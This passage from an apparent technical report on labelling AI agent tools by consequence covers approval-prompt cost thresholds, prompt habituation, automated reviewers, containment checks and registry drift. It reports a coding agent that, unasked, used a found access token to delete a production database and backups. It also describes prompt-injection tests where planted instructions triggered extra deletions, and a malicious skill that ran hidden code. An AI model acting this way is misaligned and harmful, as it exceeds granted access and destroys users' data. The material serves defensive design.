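With the illustrative values *c* = $0.10, *q* = 0.002, *r* = 0.7 and *D* = $2,000, the threshold is 0.10 / 2.80, or about 3.6%. The host should therefore ask about a tool even if it is 95% sure the tool is harmless. A labeller built to maximise accuracy would use a threshold of 50%.

With these values, and one call to each tool, labeller A's errors cost $135 and labeller B's cost $20.40. Each missed destructive tool costs $2.70, which is $2.80 in preventable damage minus the ten cents that the prompt would have cost.

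The cost of the prompt applies whether or not the tool turns out to be destructive, so a cost table should include it even when prompting is the correct decision. It is easy to enter zero for every correct decision, and Elkan found this kind of mistake in a cost table published with a well-known set of German loan data. The table listed a cost for refusing a good customer but none for refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash flow is the same either way.

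*D* has to be the average damage from the tool's unwanted calls, which can be far below the worst case that determines its class. The order-archiving tool from the section on sandboxes deletes an order on perhaps one call in a hundred. If each deletion costs $2,000, the average is $20, and a prompt on every call would cost more than it saved even if the host were certain of the tool's class. The host would do better to ask only when the customer's account is closed. Similarly, `resolve_ticket` is certainly destructive, but that class covers both a mistaken email and a lost database. With these values, a prompt before `resolve_ticket` saves money only if a mistaken email costs the company more than about $71.

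*q* changes during a session. Yao and colleagues asked agents to list some notes and delete one of them, and planted an instruction in the list to delete another. One of the five inexpensive models they tested never followed the planted instruction, but the other four carried out the extra deletion in 479 of 960 runs. With *q* at 0.5, the threshold falls to 0.014%, so the host should ask about almost anything that might be destructive. A commenter quoted in the Model Context Protocol project's post on annotations similarly suggests that once an agent has read untrusted content, the host should block or require approval for any action that could send data out.

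Most labelling methods return a class without a probability, so *p* has to be estimated by checking a sample of their labels. The human check by Yao and colleagues included only 12 harmless labels, too few to show that the error rate among them is below 3.6%. To show that with 95% confidence, someone would have to check about 83 randomly chosen harmless labels and find no errors.

The probability that a tool is destructive also depends on the share of destructive tools in the collection it comes from. If that share changes but the evidence looks the same within the destructive and non-destructive groups, a formula from Elkan converts the old probability into a new one. Of the 366 tools that Yao and colleagues labelled, 73.5% were destructive, compared with 21% in the repositories they listed in full. A tool with *p* = 20% in the first collection would have *p* = 2.3% in the second, which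 is below the threshold. The conversion is only approximate here because a filter chose the 366 tools partly by their names, so the evidence within each group isn't quite the same in both collections.

### A cost matrix for four classes

With four classes, the host has more than two ways to handle a call. In this constructed example, it reuses earlier results from pure tools, runs reads immediately, saves a copy of the data before a write, and asks before a destructive call. An unwanted write costs $10 to reverse with a saved copy and $100 without one, and saving the copy costs one cent. Treating a tool as pure when it isn't adds five cents, because the agent may use an outdated result or skip a change that the user wanted. Repeating a pure computation wastes one cent. The other values are the same as before, which gives these expected costs per call:

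| Label | Truly pure | Truly read | Truly write | Truly destructive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | $0.00 | $0.05 | $0.25 | $4.05 |
| Read | $0.01 | $0.00 | $0.20 | $4.00 |
| Write | $0.02 | $0.01 | $0.03 | $4.01 |
| Destructive | $0.11 | $0.10 | $0.16 | $1.30 |

The host multiplies each entry by the probability of that column's class, adds up each row and picks the label with the lowest expected cost. Suppose a tool has a 10% chance of being a read, 85% of being a write and 5% of being destructive. The expected cost per call is 22.7 cents for the label "write" and 21.1 cents for "destructive", so the host should ask, even though the tool is 17 times as likely to be a write as to be destructive. If the chance of a read stays at 10%, asking becomes worthwhile when the chance of the tool being destructive reaches about 4.4%. That is slightly above the earlier threshold, because a host that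 asks no longer saves a copy.

The last column accounts for almost all of the cost in this table. Confusing a pure tool with a read tool costs at most five cents, while labelling a destructive tool as a write tool costs an extra $2.71. A host that handles pure, read and write tools identically doesn't need to distinguish them.

### How much attention prompts receive

A value of 0.7 for *r* assumes that people read most prompts carefully. In 2012, Android listed an app's permissions before installation, and the user could accept them all or cancel. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, surveyed 308 users online and observed another 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions. In the laboratory, 42% of participants didn't know permissions existed. Only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what specific permissions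 allowed.

The permissions screen had some effect, since 20% of the laboratory participants could describe a time when permissions had made them cancel an installation. But it appeared before the app had done anything, and a prompt to confirm deleting a particular file may well get more attention.

Browser warnings were more effective. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) covers more than 25 million warnings shown to Firefox and Chrome users. People continued past a tenth of the malware and phishing warnings in Firefox and a quarter of those in Chrome. For warnings about connection security, the figures were a third in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome. WeLiveSecurity (2013) quotes two possible explanations from the researchers: either users ignored valid warnings, or Chrome annoyed them with invalid ones and made them less attentive. Labels that are too high produce invalid warnings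 of this kind.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accepted 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates don't by themselves prove that people approve without looking, because if users didn't want 0.2% of calls, someone who judged every prompt perfectly would still approve 99.8% of them.

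An experiment by Anthropic comes much closer to measuring *r*. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour the study measured. During each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command that would never run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

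The testers had none of their own work at risk, so they may have been less careful than developers are with their own projects. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing these prompts with an automated check. Even so, *r* would have to be about five times as high to reach the value assumed above. The other constructed values give these thresholds:

| Attention to prompts | *r* | Ask if *p* is above | Damage still expected per call to a destructive tool |
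|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumption | 70% | 3.6% | $1.20 |
| Anthropic's testers, early in a session | 17% | 15% | $3.32 |
| Constructed example of habituation | 10% | 25% | $3.60 |
| Anthropic's testers, after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 50% | $3.80 |

The threshold rises because prompts prevent less damage, not because tools have become safer. If *r* fell below 2.5%, a prompt would be worth less than ten cents even for a tool that was certainly destructive, and the host would need another defence, such as blocking or delaying the call.

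A needless prompt takes time and also makes people less attentive to later prompts. The drop from 17% to 5% over about 50 prompts averages 0.24 percentage points per prompt. If ten calls to destructive tools follow, each with $4 of expected damage before review, one needless prompt adds almost ten cents of expected damage (0.0024 × 10 × $4), which doubles its cost compared with counting time alone. This calculation assumes a steady decline, and Anthropic's two figures aren't enough to confirm that.

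Users can also switch the prompts off. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had run Claude Code in a mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start in the bypass mode. If labels that are too high lead users to do this, *r* becomes zero even for calls with correct labels.

Anthropic's replacement for these prompts, called auto mode, uses a language model to review calls. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment, regardless of how long the session had lasted. It has to balance the same two errors, as figures for an earlier version show:

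| Version of the check | Harmless calls blocked | Dangerous calls missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Fast filter, then slower reasoning about what it flagged | 0.4% | 17% |

The miss rates are rough because Anthropic measured them on only 52 real cases. If a wrong block cost ten cents and a miss cost $2,000, the fast filter alone would be cheaper whenever more than about one call in 26,000 was dangerous. Anthropic chose the second version, which interrupts the agent far less often.

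Labels still matter with an automated reviewer. In the version Anthropic describes, tools on a fixed list of read-only tools skip the review, so a destructive tool put on that list by mistake would run unchecked.

### Asking about every tool without a mild annotation

*An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* found that only 37.2% of 1,723 applications had a step that held tool calls until a person approved them. Besides the stricter default for applications described earlier, Yao and colleagues examined two other changes. They paired each of the 269 destructive tools from their sample with each of 25 applications. One such pair is a server's tool for dropping databases and the coding assistant Cline. For each pair, they determined whether the default settings ensure that a person approves the call.

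Approval can come from the application or the server. The server can ask the user a question through the application if the application supports this, which MCP calls *elicitation*. The middle columns describe destructive tools, and the last column covers tools that the study's rule-based filter had wrongly flagged.

| Change | Runs without enforced approval | Server refuses the call | User has to answer a prompt for a non-destructive tool |
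|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every application passes on servers' questions | 56.7% | 0% | 35.2% |
| Applications ask unless an annotation marks the tool as read-only or non-destructive | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Servers refuse unless the user approves through them | 0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Passing on servers' questions helps little because few servers send any. If every server refused calls without approval, most of the tools would stop working, even in some applications where the user had already approved the call, because the server can't detect that approval. Changing the applications' default is the only option in the table that removes most of the unapproved calls and leaves the tools usable.

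The remaining 5.4% are mostly under-labelled tools, which their authors declared read-only or non-destructive. This figure covers only tools that the filter flagged. Including the destructive tools it missed raises the share to at least 10.6% across all 41 applications and toolkits in the study. An application could instead ask about every tool not labelled read-only. This would also catch destructive tools whose `destructiveHint` is false, but it would cause even more prompts.

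Yao and colleagues weighted the tools to represent the registry and counted every application equally, so their results don't reflect how often people use each pair of tool and application. By this count, the change lowers the share of destructive pairs without approval by 55 percentage points and raises the share of needless prompts by 50. Counting calls instead would make the change look worse, because agents make harmless calls far more often than destructive ones. Anthropic's study of tool calls, for example, classified only 0.8% of actions as irreversible.

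If the same percentages applied to 1,000 calls with that mix, the new default would prompt users before about four more irreversible calls and cause about 500 needless prompts. With the constructed costs and *r* = 0.7, it would prevent about $12 of damage, after deducting the cost of the useful prompts, and waste $50 of the users' time. The prompt count is probably too high, since the 82.6% comes from tools that looked suspicious, and many ordinary lookups carry a read-only annotation. Still, a host would want inferred labels for unannotated tools, because it could skip the prompt on every call to a tool that it confidently classed as a read.

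Better prompts could also raise *r*. According to the Model Context Protocol project, no MCP client showed a tool's annotations in its approval prompts in March 2026. If a prompt explained why the host was asking for approval, for example because the call would email a customer, the user would have something specific to check.

### The deletion of PocketOS's database

On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (Crane, 2026) gives the account of PocketOS's founder, and *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab, 2026) gives the account of Railway, which hosted the database. The two accounts agree on the call that deleted the database.

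The agent was doing a routine task in a *staging* environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it hit a credential problem. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, which nobody had asked it to do. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used the command-line program `curl` to send Railway a POST request containing the operation `volumeDelete`. Railway's API deleted the volume and the backups without requiring confirmation. According to Crane, it took nine seconds.

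A correct label on Railway's operation wouldn't have stopped this, because the agent sent the request from the command line, where no host would have checked that label. The correct label for the command-line tool is "destructive", since it can run almost anything. A host that acted on this label would have asked for approval before the deletion, but also before every harmless command, and after 50 prompts a developer might well have approved the deletion too. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab states whether Cursor's settings required approval for commands.

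Checking the individual command would have been more likely to catch the deletion, because its text contains the word `volumeDelete`. Checking the HTTP method would not have helped, because the API uses GraphQL, which puts the operation's name in the request body, so lookups and deletions can both be POST requests to the same address. A reviewer would also have needed to know that the volume held production data. The agent wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and a developer who saw only the volume's ID could have made the same guess.

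A narrower token could have prevented the deletion even without a label. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it could delete volumes. He complains that Railway's tokens can't be restricted at all. Abdelwahab writes that they could be limited to one project or environment, but concedes that the process for creating them didn't make this option obvious. If the token had been limited to staging, Railway would probably have refused the request.

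PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent a day helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the database, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware. Railway's dashboard already let users undo a deletion within 48 hours, and the company then extended this to the API. On EffectWorld's scale, the same `volumeDelete` request now counts as a write for the first 48 hours and as destructive after that.

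## Checking declared labels against inferred effects

A host can use an inferred label to check a declared one instead of choosing between them. The tool's author declares what the tool may do, and a program compares that declaration with the code. The program may find effects that the author forgot or hid, though the author may also know about effects that the code doesn't show.

The comparison is more informative with sets of effects than with single classes, because a class such as "write" doesn't show what the tool changes. If *D* is the set of effects that the author declares and *A* the set that the program infers, the declaration passes when it includes every inferred effect:

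$$A \subseteq D$$

This is the *containment* test. *A* ∖ *D* holds the effects that the author didn't declare, and *D* ∖ *A* holds the declared effects that the program didn't find. Depending on which of these are empty, there are four outcomes:

| Outcome | *A* ∖ *D* | *D* ∖ *A* | What a registry should do | What a host should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match | Empty | Empty | Publish the tool | Use the declared label |
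| Under-declared | Not empty | Empty | Return the tool to its author with the code that shows the effect | Use the more severe label |
| Over-declared | Empty | Not empty | Publish it, and ask the author about the extra effects | Keep the declared label |
| Mixed | Not empty | Not empty | Check whether both differences are the same effect under two names; if not, return the tool | Use the more severe label |

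A mixed result can be a false alarm. For example, an author may declare that a tool reads environment variables, while the program reports that it reads credentials. Both labels are correct if one of those variables holds an access key.

A tool that declares effects it doesn't have still passes the test. Metere (2026) allows this in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* because an operator can easily notice an unused declaration, whereas an undeclared effect is dangerous. For MCP annotations, over-declaring mainly leads to extra prompts.

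Over-declaring is sometimes harmful, though. Agent skills have an optional field that lists tools, and Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Maliciousness* that the skill format treats the listed tools as pre-approved. In at least one major agent, listing a tool removes its confirmation prompts but doesn't block unlisted tools. A registry should therefore ask skill authors to delete from this field any tools that the skill doesn't use.

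The inferred set is also rarely exact. A sound analysis gives a set *A*ₘₐₓ that may be too large, and recorded runs give a set *A*ₘᵢₙ that may be too small. If *A*ₘₐₓ ⊆ *D*, the declaration covers every effect of the kind analysed. If *A*ₘᵢₙ contains an effect outside *D*, the declaration is wrong. Otherwise the test is inconclusive, and someone has to examine the effects in *A*ₘₐₓ that are neither declared nor observed.

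### Effect type systems

Some compilers run this test on every function. An ordinary type system works out what kind of value an expression returns. An *effect type system* also works out what the expression may do, and records both in one judgement:

$$\Gamma \vdash e : \tau \;!\; \varepsilon$$

Given the types of the variables in Γ, the expression *e* returns a value of type τ and has no effects outside the set ε. For example, `read_file("notes.txt")` might have the type and effect `string ! {file read}`. A second rule lets a smaller set of effects pass for a larger one:

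$$\frac{\Gamma \vdash e : \tau \;!\; \varepsilon \qquad \varepsilon \subseteq \varepsilon'}{\Gamma \vdash e : \tau \;!\; \varepsilon'}$$

The compiler checks a function's declared effects before the program runs. If an author declares that a function may read and write files, the compiler accepts a body that only reads them but rejects one that also contacts the network.

In a language with effect types, the compiler combines the effects of nested calls much as a side-effect analysis does, but it better handles calls such as `ACTIONS[name](ticket)`, where the program chooses the function at run time. The type of the functions in the `ACTIONS` dictionary also limits their effects, and the compiler checks each function against that limit when a programmer adds it.

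Lucassen and Gifford described such a system in 1988 as a way to find expressions that a parallel computer could run at the same time. Koka, a later research language, combines effect types with practical inference (Tan, Wang and colleagues, *ETAS*, 2026), so its compiler can work out many effects that programmers would otherwise have to write down.

### Three proposals for agents

In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) have an agent write short Scala 3 programs instead of making separate tool calls. A program can reach files or the network only through an object that grants access, called a capability. Each function's type lists the capabilities it may use. Secret text arrives in a wrapper that accepts only functions whose list is empty, so the compiler allows a function that counts the words in the text but rejects one that copies the text to a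 file.

They tested two models in 131 trials each, with planted instructions or direct requests to reveal secrets. With the wrapper, no secret appeared in either model's output. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept the secrets in 98.5% of trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 91.6%. MiniMax revealed them in eight of the 11 trials where the user asked for them. Writing Scala instead of making normal tool calls did little harm to performance on ordinary tasks. Three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher on simulated customer service when they wrote Scala. On a set of software problems, MiniMax fixed 41.7% with Scala and 43.3% with normal tool calls.

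The agent's code has to stay within a "safe mode" that forbids reflection and unchecked type conversions. Somebody also has to write a typed version of each tool and vouch for the library code that the compiler can't check. If the agent starts an external program, the types don't limit what that program does, and the only protection left is a list of permitted commands.

In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) also require the application around the agent to be in the same language as the agent's code. They use Haskell, where a function's type shows whether it can have effects. Their example is an agent that compiles bibliographies and may save only entries from the database DBLP. The programmer defines an effect type with three operations: searching DBLP, fetching an entry and saving a fetched entry. The agent's program must have this type. Haskell's normal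 function for writing files has a different type, so the compiler rejects a program that uses it to save an invented entry.

The researchers tested a policy about data flow on simulated office-chat tasks. All four models resisted the standard attacks even without the policy, so the researchers simulated the worst case by forcing sub-agents to carry out the planted instructions:

| | With the policy | Without the policy |
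|---|---|---|
| Attacks resisted, out of 735 per model | 735 for every model | 425 to 621 |
| Tasks completed, out of 735 per model | 294 to 351 | 494 to 558 |

The policy stopped every attack but also blocked a lot of legitimate work. A host could use such a policy to decide which calls need the user's approval.

ETAS is a new language in which developers declare the effects of tools, agents and whole workflows. A tool that reads source code carries the declaration `![Repo.read]`, and the compiler checks the tool's body against it. ETAS also keeps an ordered summary of the operations that a program requests, including those that never take effect. In a dry run, for example, a *handler* intercepts a write and changes nothing, so the write disappears from the program's outside effects. The summary still includes it, which matters if the request came from a reviewer that should only read. A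 developer can also require an approval request before any write. This rule covers only the order of requests, so the program must still check whether the user agreed.

Tan and colleagues prove that a program's completed outside operations stay within the effects that the compiler derived. In small tests, the compiler accepted two valid programs and rejected four altered ones, including one that lacked an approval request. A developer has to write the tool in ETAS to get these checks. The researchers' own coding agent, written in ETAS, has 7,671 lines.

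All three systems also rely on someone describing the basic operations correctly. If a library declares that an operation only reads, the compiler accepts this, much as a side-effect analysis accepts its table of library calls.

### Behavioral Integrity Verification

Existing tools and skills are mostly in languages without effect types, so a checker has to build both sets itself. Wu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills*, do this for skills. The three researchers work at the security company Palo Alto Networks. Their system, BIV, describes both sides with the same 29 capabilities:

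| Category | Capabilities | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 4 | Send a web request, download and run a program |
| Files | 7 | Read project files, list a folder, write, delete |
| Running programs | 4 | Start a program, run text as code |
| Environment | 3 | Read one variable, read all variables |
| Encoding | 3 | Encrypt, compress |
| Credentials | 3 | Read a password, send it elsewhere |
| Instructions to the agent | 5 | Override other instructions, hide an action from the user |

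BIV extracts a skill's declared and actual capabilities separately. For the declared capabilities, a parser reads the structured fields of the skill's metadata, and a language model reads the descriptions. For the actual capabilities, code analysers look for operations in the scripts, and the model reads the instructions that the skill gives to an agent. The model must quote a passage for each capability it reports, and BIV discards the claim if that passage isn't in the skill. This check removed 5.7% of the model's claims.

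BIV's Python analyser follows data between functions, while its JavaScript and shell script analysers match patterns within single files. BIV therefore misses data flows that cross between JavaScript files, as well as calls that a program chooses at run time.

Wu and colleagues ran BIV on 49,943 skills from the registry for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and found 250,706 deviations. They report that 80.0% of the skills had at least one, excluding deviations that didn't fit any of the 137 groups into which they sorted the results. Including those deviations and counting same-named skills separately raises the figure to 91.0%.

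Both percentages count differences in either direction, so neither is the share of skills that fail the containment test. About 46% of the deviations were capabilities that the skill declared but didn't appear to use, which the test allows. The other 135,187 were undeclared capabilities.

#### Oversight and intent

Wu and colleagues then classified the likely cause of 163,754 deviations, using fifteen fixed rules for just under half and a language model for the rest. They attributed 81.1% to developers' oversight and 18.9% to hostile intent. The oversight share includes 8,004 ambiguous cases, and excluding them from the analysis lowers it to 80.1%.

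A registry that examines only undeclared capabilities would find a higher share of hostile deviations, because unused declarations are nearly always harmless mistakes. If all the hostile deviations were undeclared capabilities, about 31% of the undeclared capabilities in the classified groups would be hostile.

But the classifier may also exaggerate hostility. One rule labels a skill "credential theft" when it combines a credential with an outgoing request, and BIV doesn't record where the request goes. A weather skill that sends its access key to its own weather service could therefore get this label. Another rule treats every undeclared instruction-level capability as an attempt to take over the agent, so the reported 96% hostile share in that category is largely a result of the rule. The human checks didn't cover these judgements of intent.

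### How the rate depends on the categories

The share of skills with a deviation depends on how finely the checker divides effects. Suppose a skill has the description "Back up the notes in this project", and its code lists the folder, reads the notes, compresses them and saves a copy.

| Categories | Declared | Inferred | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIV's 29 capabilities | Read project files, write files | The same, plus list a folder and compress data | Two undeclared capabilities |
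| Capslock's `FILES` | File access | File access | Match |
| EffectWorld's classes | Write | Write | Match |

This holds in general. If a function *g* assigns every fine category to a broader one, then

$$A \subseteq D \;\Rightarrow\; g(A) \subseteq g(D)$$

Merging categories can make a failing skill pass, but not the reverse. Given the same skills and evidence, a checker with merged categories will therefore report the same failure rate or a lower one.

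For approval decisions, BIV's categories are too fine in some places and too coarse in others. Compressing data has no effect outside the program, so failing to declare it shouldn't change a label. But BIV, like Capslock, doesn't distinguish a web lookup from a payment, so a skill's declared and inferred capabilities could match on all 29 categories and its consequence class could still be wrong. BIV's severity ratings don't fill this gap, because they reflect how useful a capability is to an attacker. For example, BIV rates deleting a file as medium and reading an environment variable as high.

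The results of these checks depend as much on what counts as a declaration as on the categories. BIV counts a capability as declared if the prose description mentions it. Pandey and colleagues looked only at the optional field for pre-approved tools. They studied skills from two marketplaces and grouped capabilities into eleven types. Of the 6,061 skills whose metadata they could parse, only 770 (12.7%) declared anything, and 59% of those declared less than the skill could do.

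Authors on the ClawHub marketplace filled in the field about twice as often as those on the skillsmp marketplace, but 88% of their declarations were incomplete, compared with 31% on skillsmp. A registry that made the field compulsory might therefore get many more declarations without getting accurate ones. The field also has no way to express access to credentials, so even a careful author can't make it complete.

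### How often the alarms are right

A registry can return a tool to its author only if most of its alarms are correct. For BIV, two people who hadn't seen the classifier's output checked 150 deviations, judging whether the recorded evidence supported the claim that the skill had the capability. Both reached an answer on 122, and the evidence supported between 87.7% and 97.5% of those claims. The range comes from 12 cases where they agreed about what the skill did but disagreed about the category.

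Language models upheld a smaller share of BIV's capability claims. In a separate sample from 69 skills, Gemini 3.1 Pro upheld 73.7% and GPT-OSS 120B upheld 48.5%. The panel, which included BIV's own model, estimated BIV's recall at roughly 65 to 70%. With recall that low, a match between BIV's findings and a declaration is weak evidence that the declaration is complete.

Wu and colleagues also used BIV to detect malicious skills. They tested it on 404 malicious and 502 harmless skills, and compared it with the rule-based part of a Cisco scanner and with giving Claude Opus 4.6 the whole skill in a single prompt. The last column shows how many alarms would be correct if 5% of skills were malicious, which is close to the 5.4% that Pandey and colleagues judged malicious or suspicious.

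| Method | Malicious skills found | Harmless skills flagged | Alarms right in the test | Alarms right at 5% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's rules | 35% | 18.1% | 61% | 9% |
| Single prompt | 69% | 0.6% | 99% | 86% |
| BIV | 93% | 2.2% | 97% | 69% |

At that rate, about ten of every eleven alarms from the rules would be false. The researchers generated all but 44 of the malicious skills, and the results are worse on the 44 real ones. BIV found 64% of these, and 74% of its alarms on the set containing them were correct. The rules found 39%, and 20% of their alarms on that set were correct.

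These figures are for detecting malice, which is a different task from checking a label. DCIChecker looks for mismatches between descriptions and code, and about 96% of its alarms were correct. A checker can reliably tell whether code sends data even if it can't reliably tell whether the author meant harm, so a registry should report the undeclared effect to the author without accusing them of malice.

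Comparing a skill's declared capabilities with its inferred ones can be more dependable than asking a model whether the skill is safe. One malicious skill edited presentations and declared only file access, but one line of its 38 KB script decoded hidden text and ran it as code, which gave a remote attacker control of the machine. Claude Opus 4.6 rated the skill safe even when given BIV's evidence, but BIV still flagged it because a fixed rule overrides the model when a skill has undeclared capabilities this severe.

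### A proof of containment

BIV produces evidence that a person can review, while Metere wants a proof that a host can check automatically. In his definition, a skill exhibits containment if every capability that appears in a session is one that it declared. He combines three methods:

1. A sound analysis lists everything that the skill's scripts might do.
2. A typed check rejects any tool call from the model that needs an undeclared capability.
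3. A search tries all sequences of calls up to a fixed length and looks for a violation.

With ten declared capabilities and up to eight calls, there are at most 11⁸, or about 214 million, sequences to consider.

The proposal treats the language model as an adversary, but it assumes that the host can intercept every tool call, keeps a correct log and follows fixed rules in its decisions. It also assumes that the analysis finds all the scripts' effects. Metere writes that existing analysers compute the necessary set of effects for mainstream scripting languages. That is optimistic, given that Xu and Møller had to block some JavaScript features at run time to make their own analysis sound. Without such blocking, a proof could rely on an incomplete list of effects.

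Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, offers a similar guarantee with four levels of access: none, read, write and admin. In his test on 270 malicious and 270 harmless skills, the system flagged no harmless skills, but the reported scores imply that it missed 20 malicious ones. Such misses are consistent with the theorem, which covers only effects within the system's model and doesn't rule out a harmful skill that declares everything it does. Tracking data through the skills found nothing that simpler pattern matching had missed.

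A host also has to decide what a successful check entitles a tool to do. Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, links this to four levels of verification:

| Level | What has happened | Irreversible calls that the skill declared |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Nobody has vouched for the skill | The host asks a person every time |
| Declared | A trusted signer has examined it | The host approves them automatically |
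| Tested | It has also passed tests by simulated attackers | The same, with checks during the session |
| Formal | A tool has produced a proof | The same as for "tested" |

At the "declared" level and above, a skill that correctly declares payments can make them without asking the user. This interrupts the user less, but containment doesn't show that the user wants a particular payment. A host that uses consequence classes should instead trust the label and still ask the user about destructive calls.

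### What marketplaces check

Marketplaces could run the containment test before they publish a tool, but the skill marketplaces in these studies don't appear to require it. Pandey and colleagues found that nothing compares a skill's list of pre-approved tools with what the skill contains. According to the marketplaces' documentation, skillsmp scans skills for security problems at installation, while ClawHub describes no mandatory review before publication. The researchers didn't test either process.

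Bhardwaj reports that OpenClaw's marketplace requires neither a formal review nor a declaration of capabilities. Anthropic moderates its official collection of skills, but he found no formal limit on what those skills can do when they run. Moderation may keep out obviously malicious skills, but a host can't treat it as evidence that a declared label is right.

### The containment test on resolve_ticket

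The result for `resolve_ticket` depends on which declaration the checker uses:

| Declaration | Inferred from the code | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The annotations, which correspond to write | A class between write and destructive | Undecided |
| The description, "Mark a support ticket as resolved" | A request to the helpdesk and a write to a log file | Under-declared, because the description doesn't mention the log |
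| A constructed effect type that lists the request and the log | The same two effects | Match |

In the second row, BIV's language model may or may not treat "support ticket" as implying a request to a helpdesk. The log file would count as undeclared either way. If the tool's author added "and write a log entry" to the description, the tool could pass even though its label was still too mild. An effect type that is too mild could also pass, because the compiler relies only on what somebody declared about the helpdesk request.

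Suppose the helpdesk's administrator then tells the author about the email, and the author adds "emails the customer" to the declaration. The checker finds no email in the code, so it reports the tool as over-declared but still passes it. The host can now correctly label the tool destructive. But if the registry automatically deleted declarations that its analysis couldn't confirm, it would remove the only warning that the customer will receive an email.

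## Keeping labels correct as code and services change

A correct label can become wrong even if nobody edits it. Suppose the administrator of the helpdesk behind `resolve_ticket` has turned off emails to customers. The tool's correct label is then just "write", and a host could let it run unattended. That label becomes wrong if somebody turns the emails back on, or if the tool's author releases a version that does something more serious.

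Defining a class by its worst case doesn't prevent this. If the worst case covered every future version and setting, nearly every tool that uses a remote service would be destructive. A useful label therefore assumes that some things stay as they were when somebody examined them. A host can check only some of these:

| What may change | What the host can observe |
|---|---|
| The tool's definition | All of it, by requesting the tool list again |
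| The server's code | The installed files if the server runs locally, but usually nothing if it is remote |
| The libraries that the server uses | Their versions and files, if the server runs locally |
| Settings | Local ones such as `HELPDESK`, but not those of a remote server |
| The service's API | The OpenAPI document, if the service publishes one |
| The service's own code, rules and data | Very little, because its replies can stay the same |

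### How often registry entries change

*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) tracked 19,099 servers in the official MCP registry through 120 snapshots over 88.6 days. Descriptions changed for only 8.6% of the servers, while some part of the entry changed for 24.8%. Among servers that appeared in enough snapshots to track properly, three quarters had entries that never changed, and the 5% with the most changes accounted for 61% of all changes.

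Even with changes this concentrated, re-examining only the 5% of servers that had changed most in the past would have missed most of those that changed later in Bharti's test. Bharti ranked servers by their past description changes, and the top 5% included only about 20% of the servers already in the registry that later changed their descriptions. The share falls to about 10% when servers that joined after the ranking are included, because they made up roughly half of all the servers that changed.

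Past changes help predict future ones. A server that had changed its description before had a 13.8% chance of doing so in the next period, compared with 2.8% for the others. But only 613 of the 12,193 servers in the ranking had any past description change. At these rates, about 85 of the 613 would change their descriptions in the next period, as would about 324 of the rest, so checking only the 613 would miss about four fifths of the changes. The ranking orders the remaining servers arbitrarily because they have no past changes to rank by.

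Bharti recommends re-examining a description as soon as its text changes, which happens about 20 times a day across the registry, and re-examining every entry periodically. Checking every entry weekly would mean checking about 2,700 a day.

These figures describe only the short text in the registry. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) examined 72,606 version records from the registry and found no tool definitions, because the registry doesn't store them. A host that watches only the registry therefore can't detect changes to a tool's definition or code.

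The registry records where a remote server runs. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 370 had moved to a different host while keeping their name. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

Many remote servers also become unreachable. Of the 464 internet-facing servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July 2026, 193 (41.6%) could not be reached three days later. He suggests that many were test deployments, restarting services or programs on developers' laptops, so some probably came back. A label attached to a server's address is unreliable because a different program may later answer there, and the original server may return at a new address without its label.

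### The postmark-mcp update

In September 2025, an update turned a working email tool into one that stole messages. The npm package `postmark-mcp` let agents send email through Postmark, a company that says it had no involvement with the package. According to the security company Koi, the developer had copied the code from Postmark's official repository, and the first 15 versions worked normally. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a hidden copy (BCC) of every email to an outside address.

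The 15 harmless versions that preceded the malicious one offered little protection. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the package's upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September, so the developer may have released all 15 within two days.

A host can detect some updates with a *fingerprint*, a short value that is computed from data and almost certainly changes when the data does. Koi reports that only the BCC line changed in version 1.0.16. A fingerprint of the tool's name, description and input schema would therefore have stayed the same, but a fingerprint of the package's files would have changed.

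The package fingerprint changes with every update, even a harmless one, so a change shows only that somebody should look at the code. In this case, comparing the two versions would easily have revealed the new line.

The tool's consequence class didn't change either, since sending email was already destructive. A host that asked for approval before every email would still have asked, but it wouldn't have shown the user the BCC address, because the server added it after approval. A list of approved network destinations might not have stopped the hidden copies, since the emails presumably still went through Postmark's service. To catch such an update, the host has to store the tool's effects in more detail than its class, including who receives the data.

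Koi also points out that deleting the package from npm, as the developer later did, doesn't remove installed copies. A host could have checked its installed packages against a public list of malicious ones, such as OSV's, but OSV's entry for this package, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), dates from 26 September, nine days after the malicious release.

### Pinned versions and fingerprints

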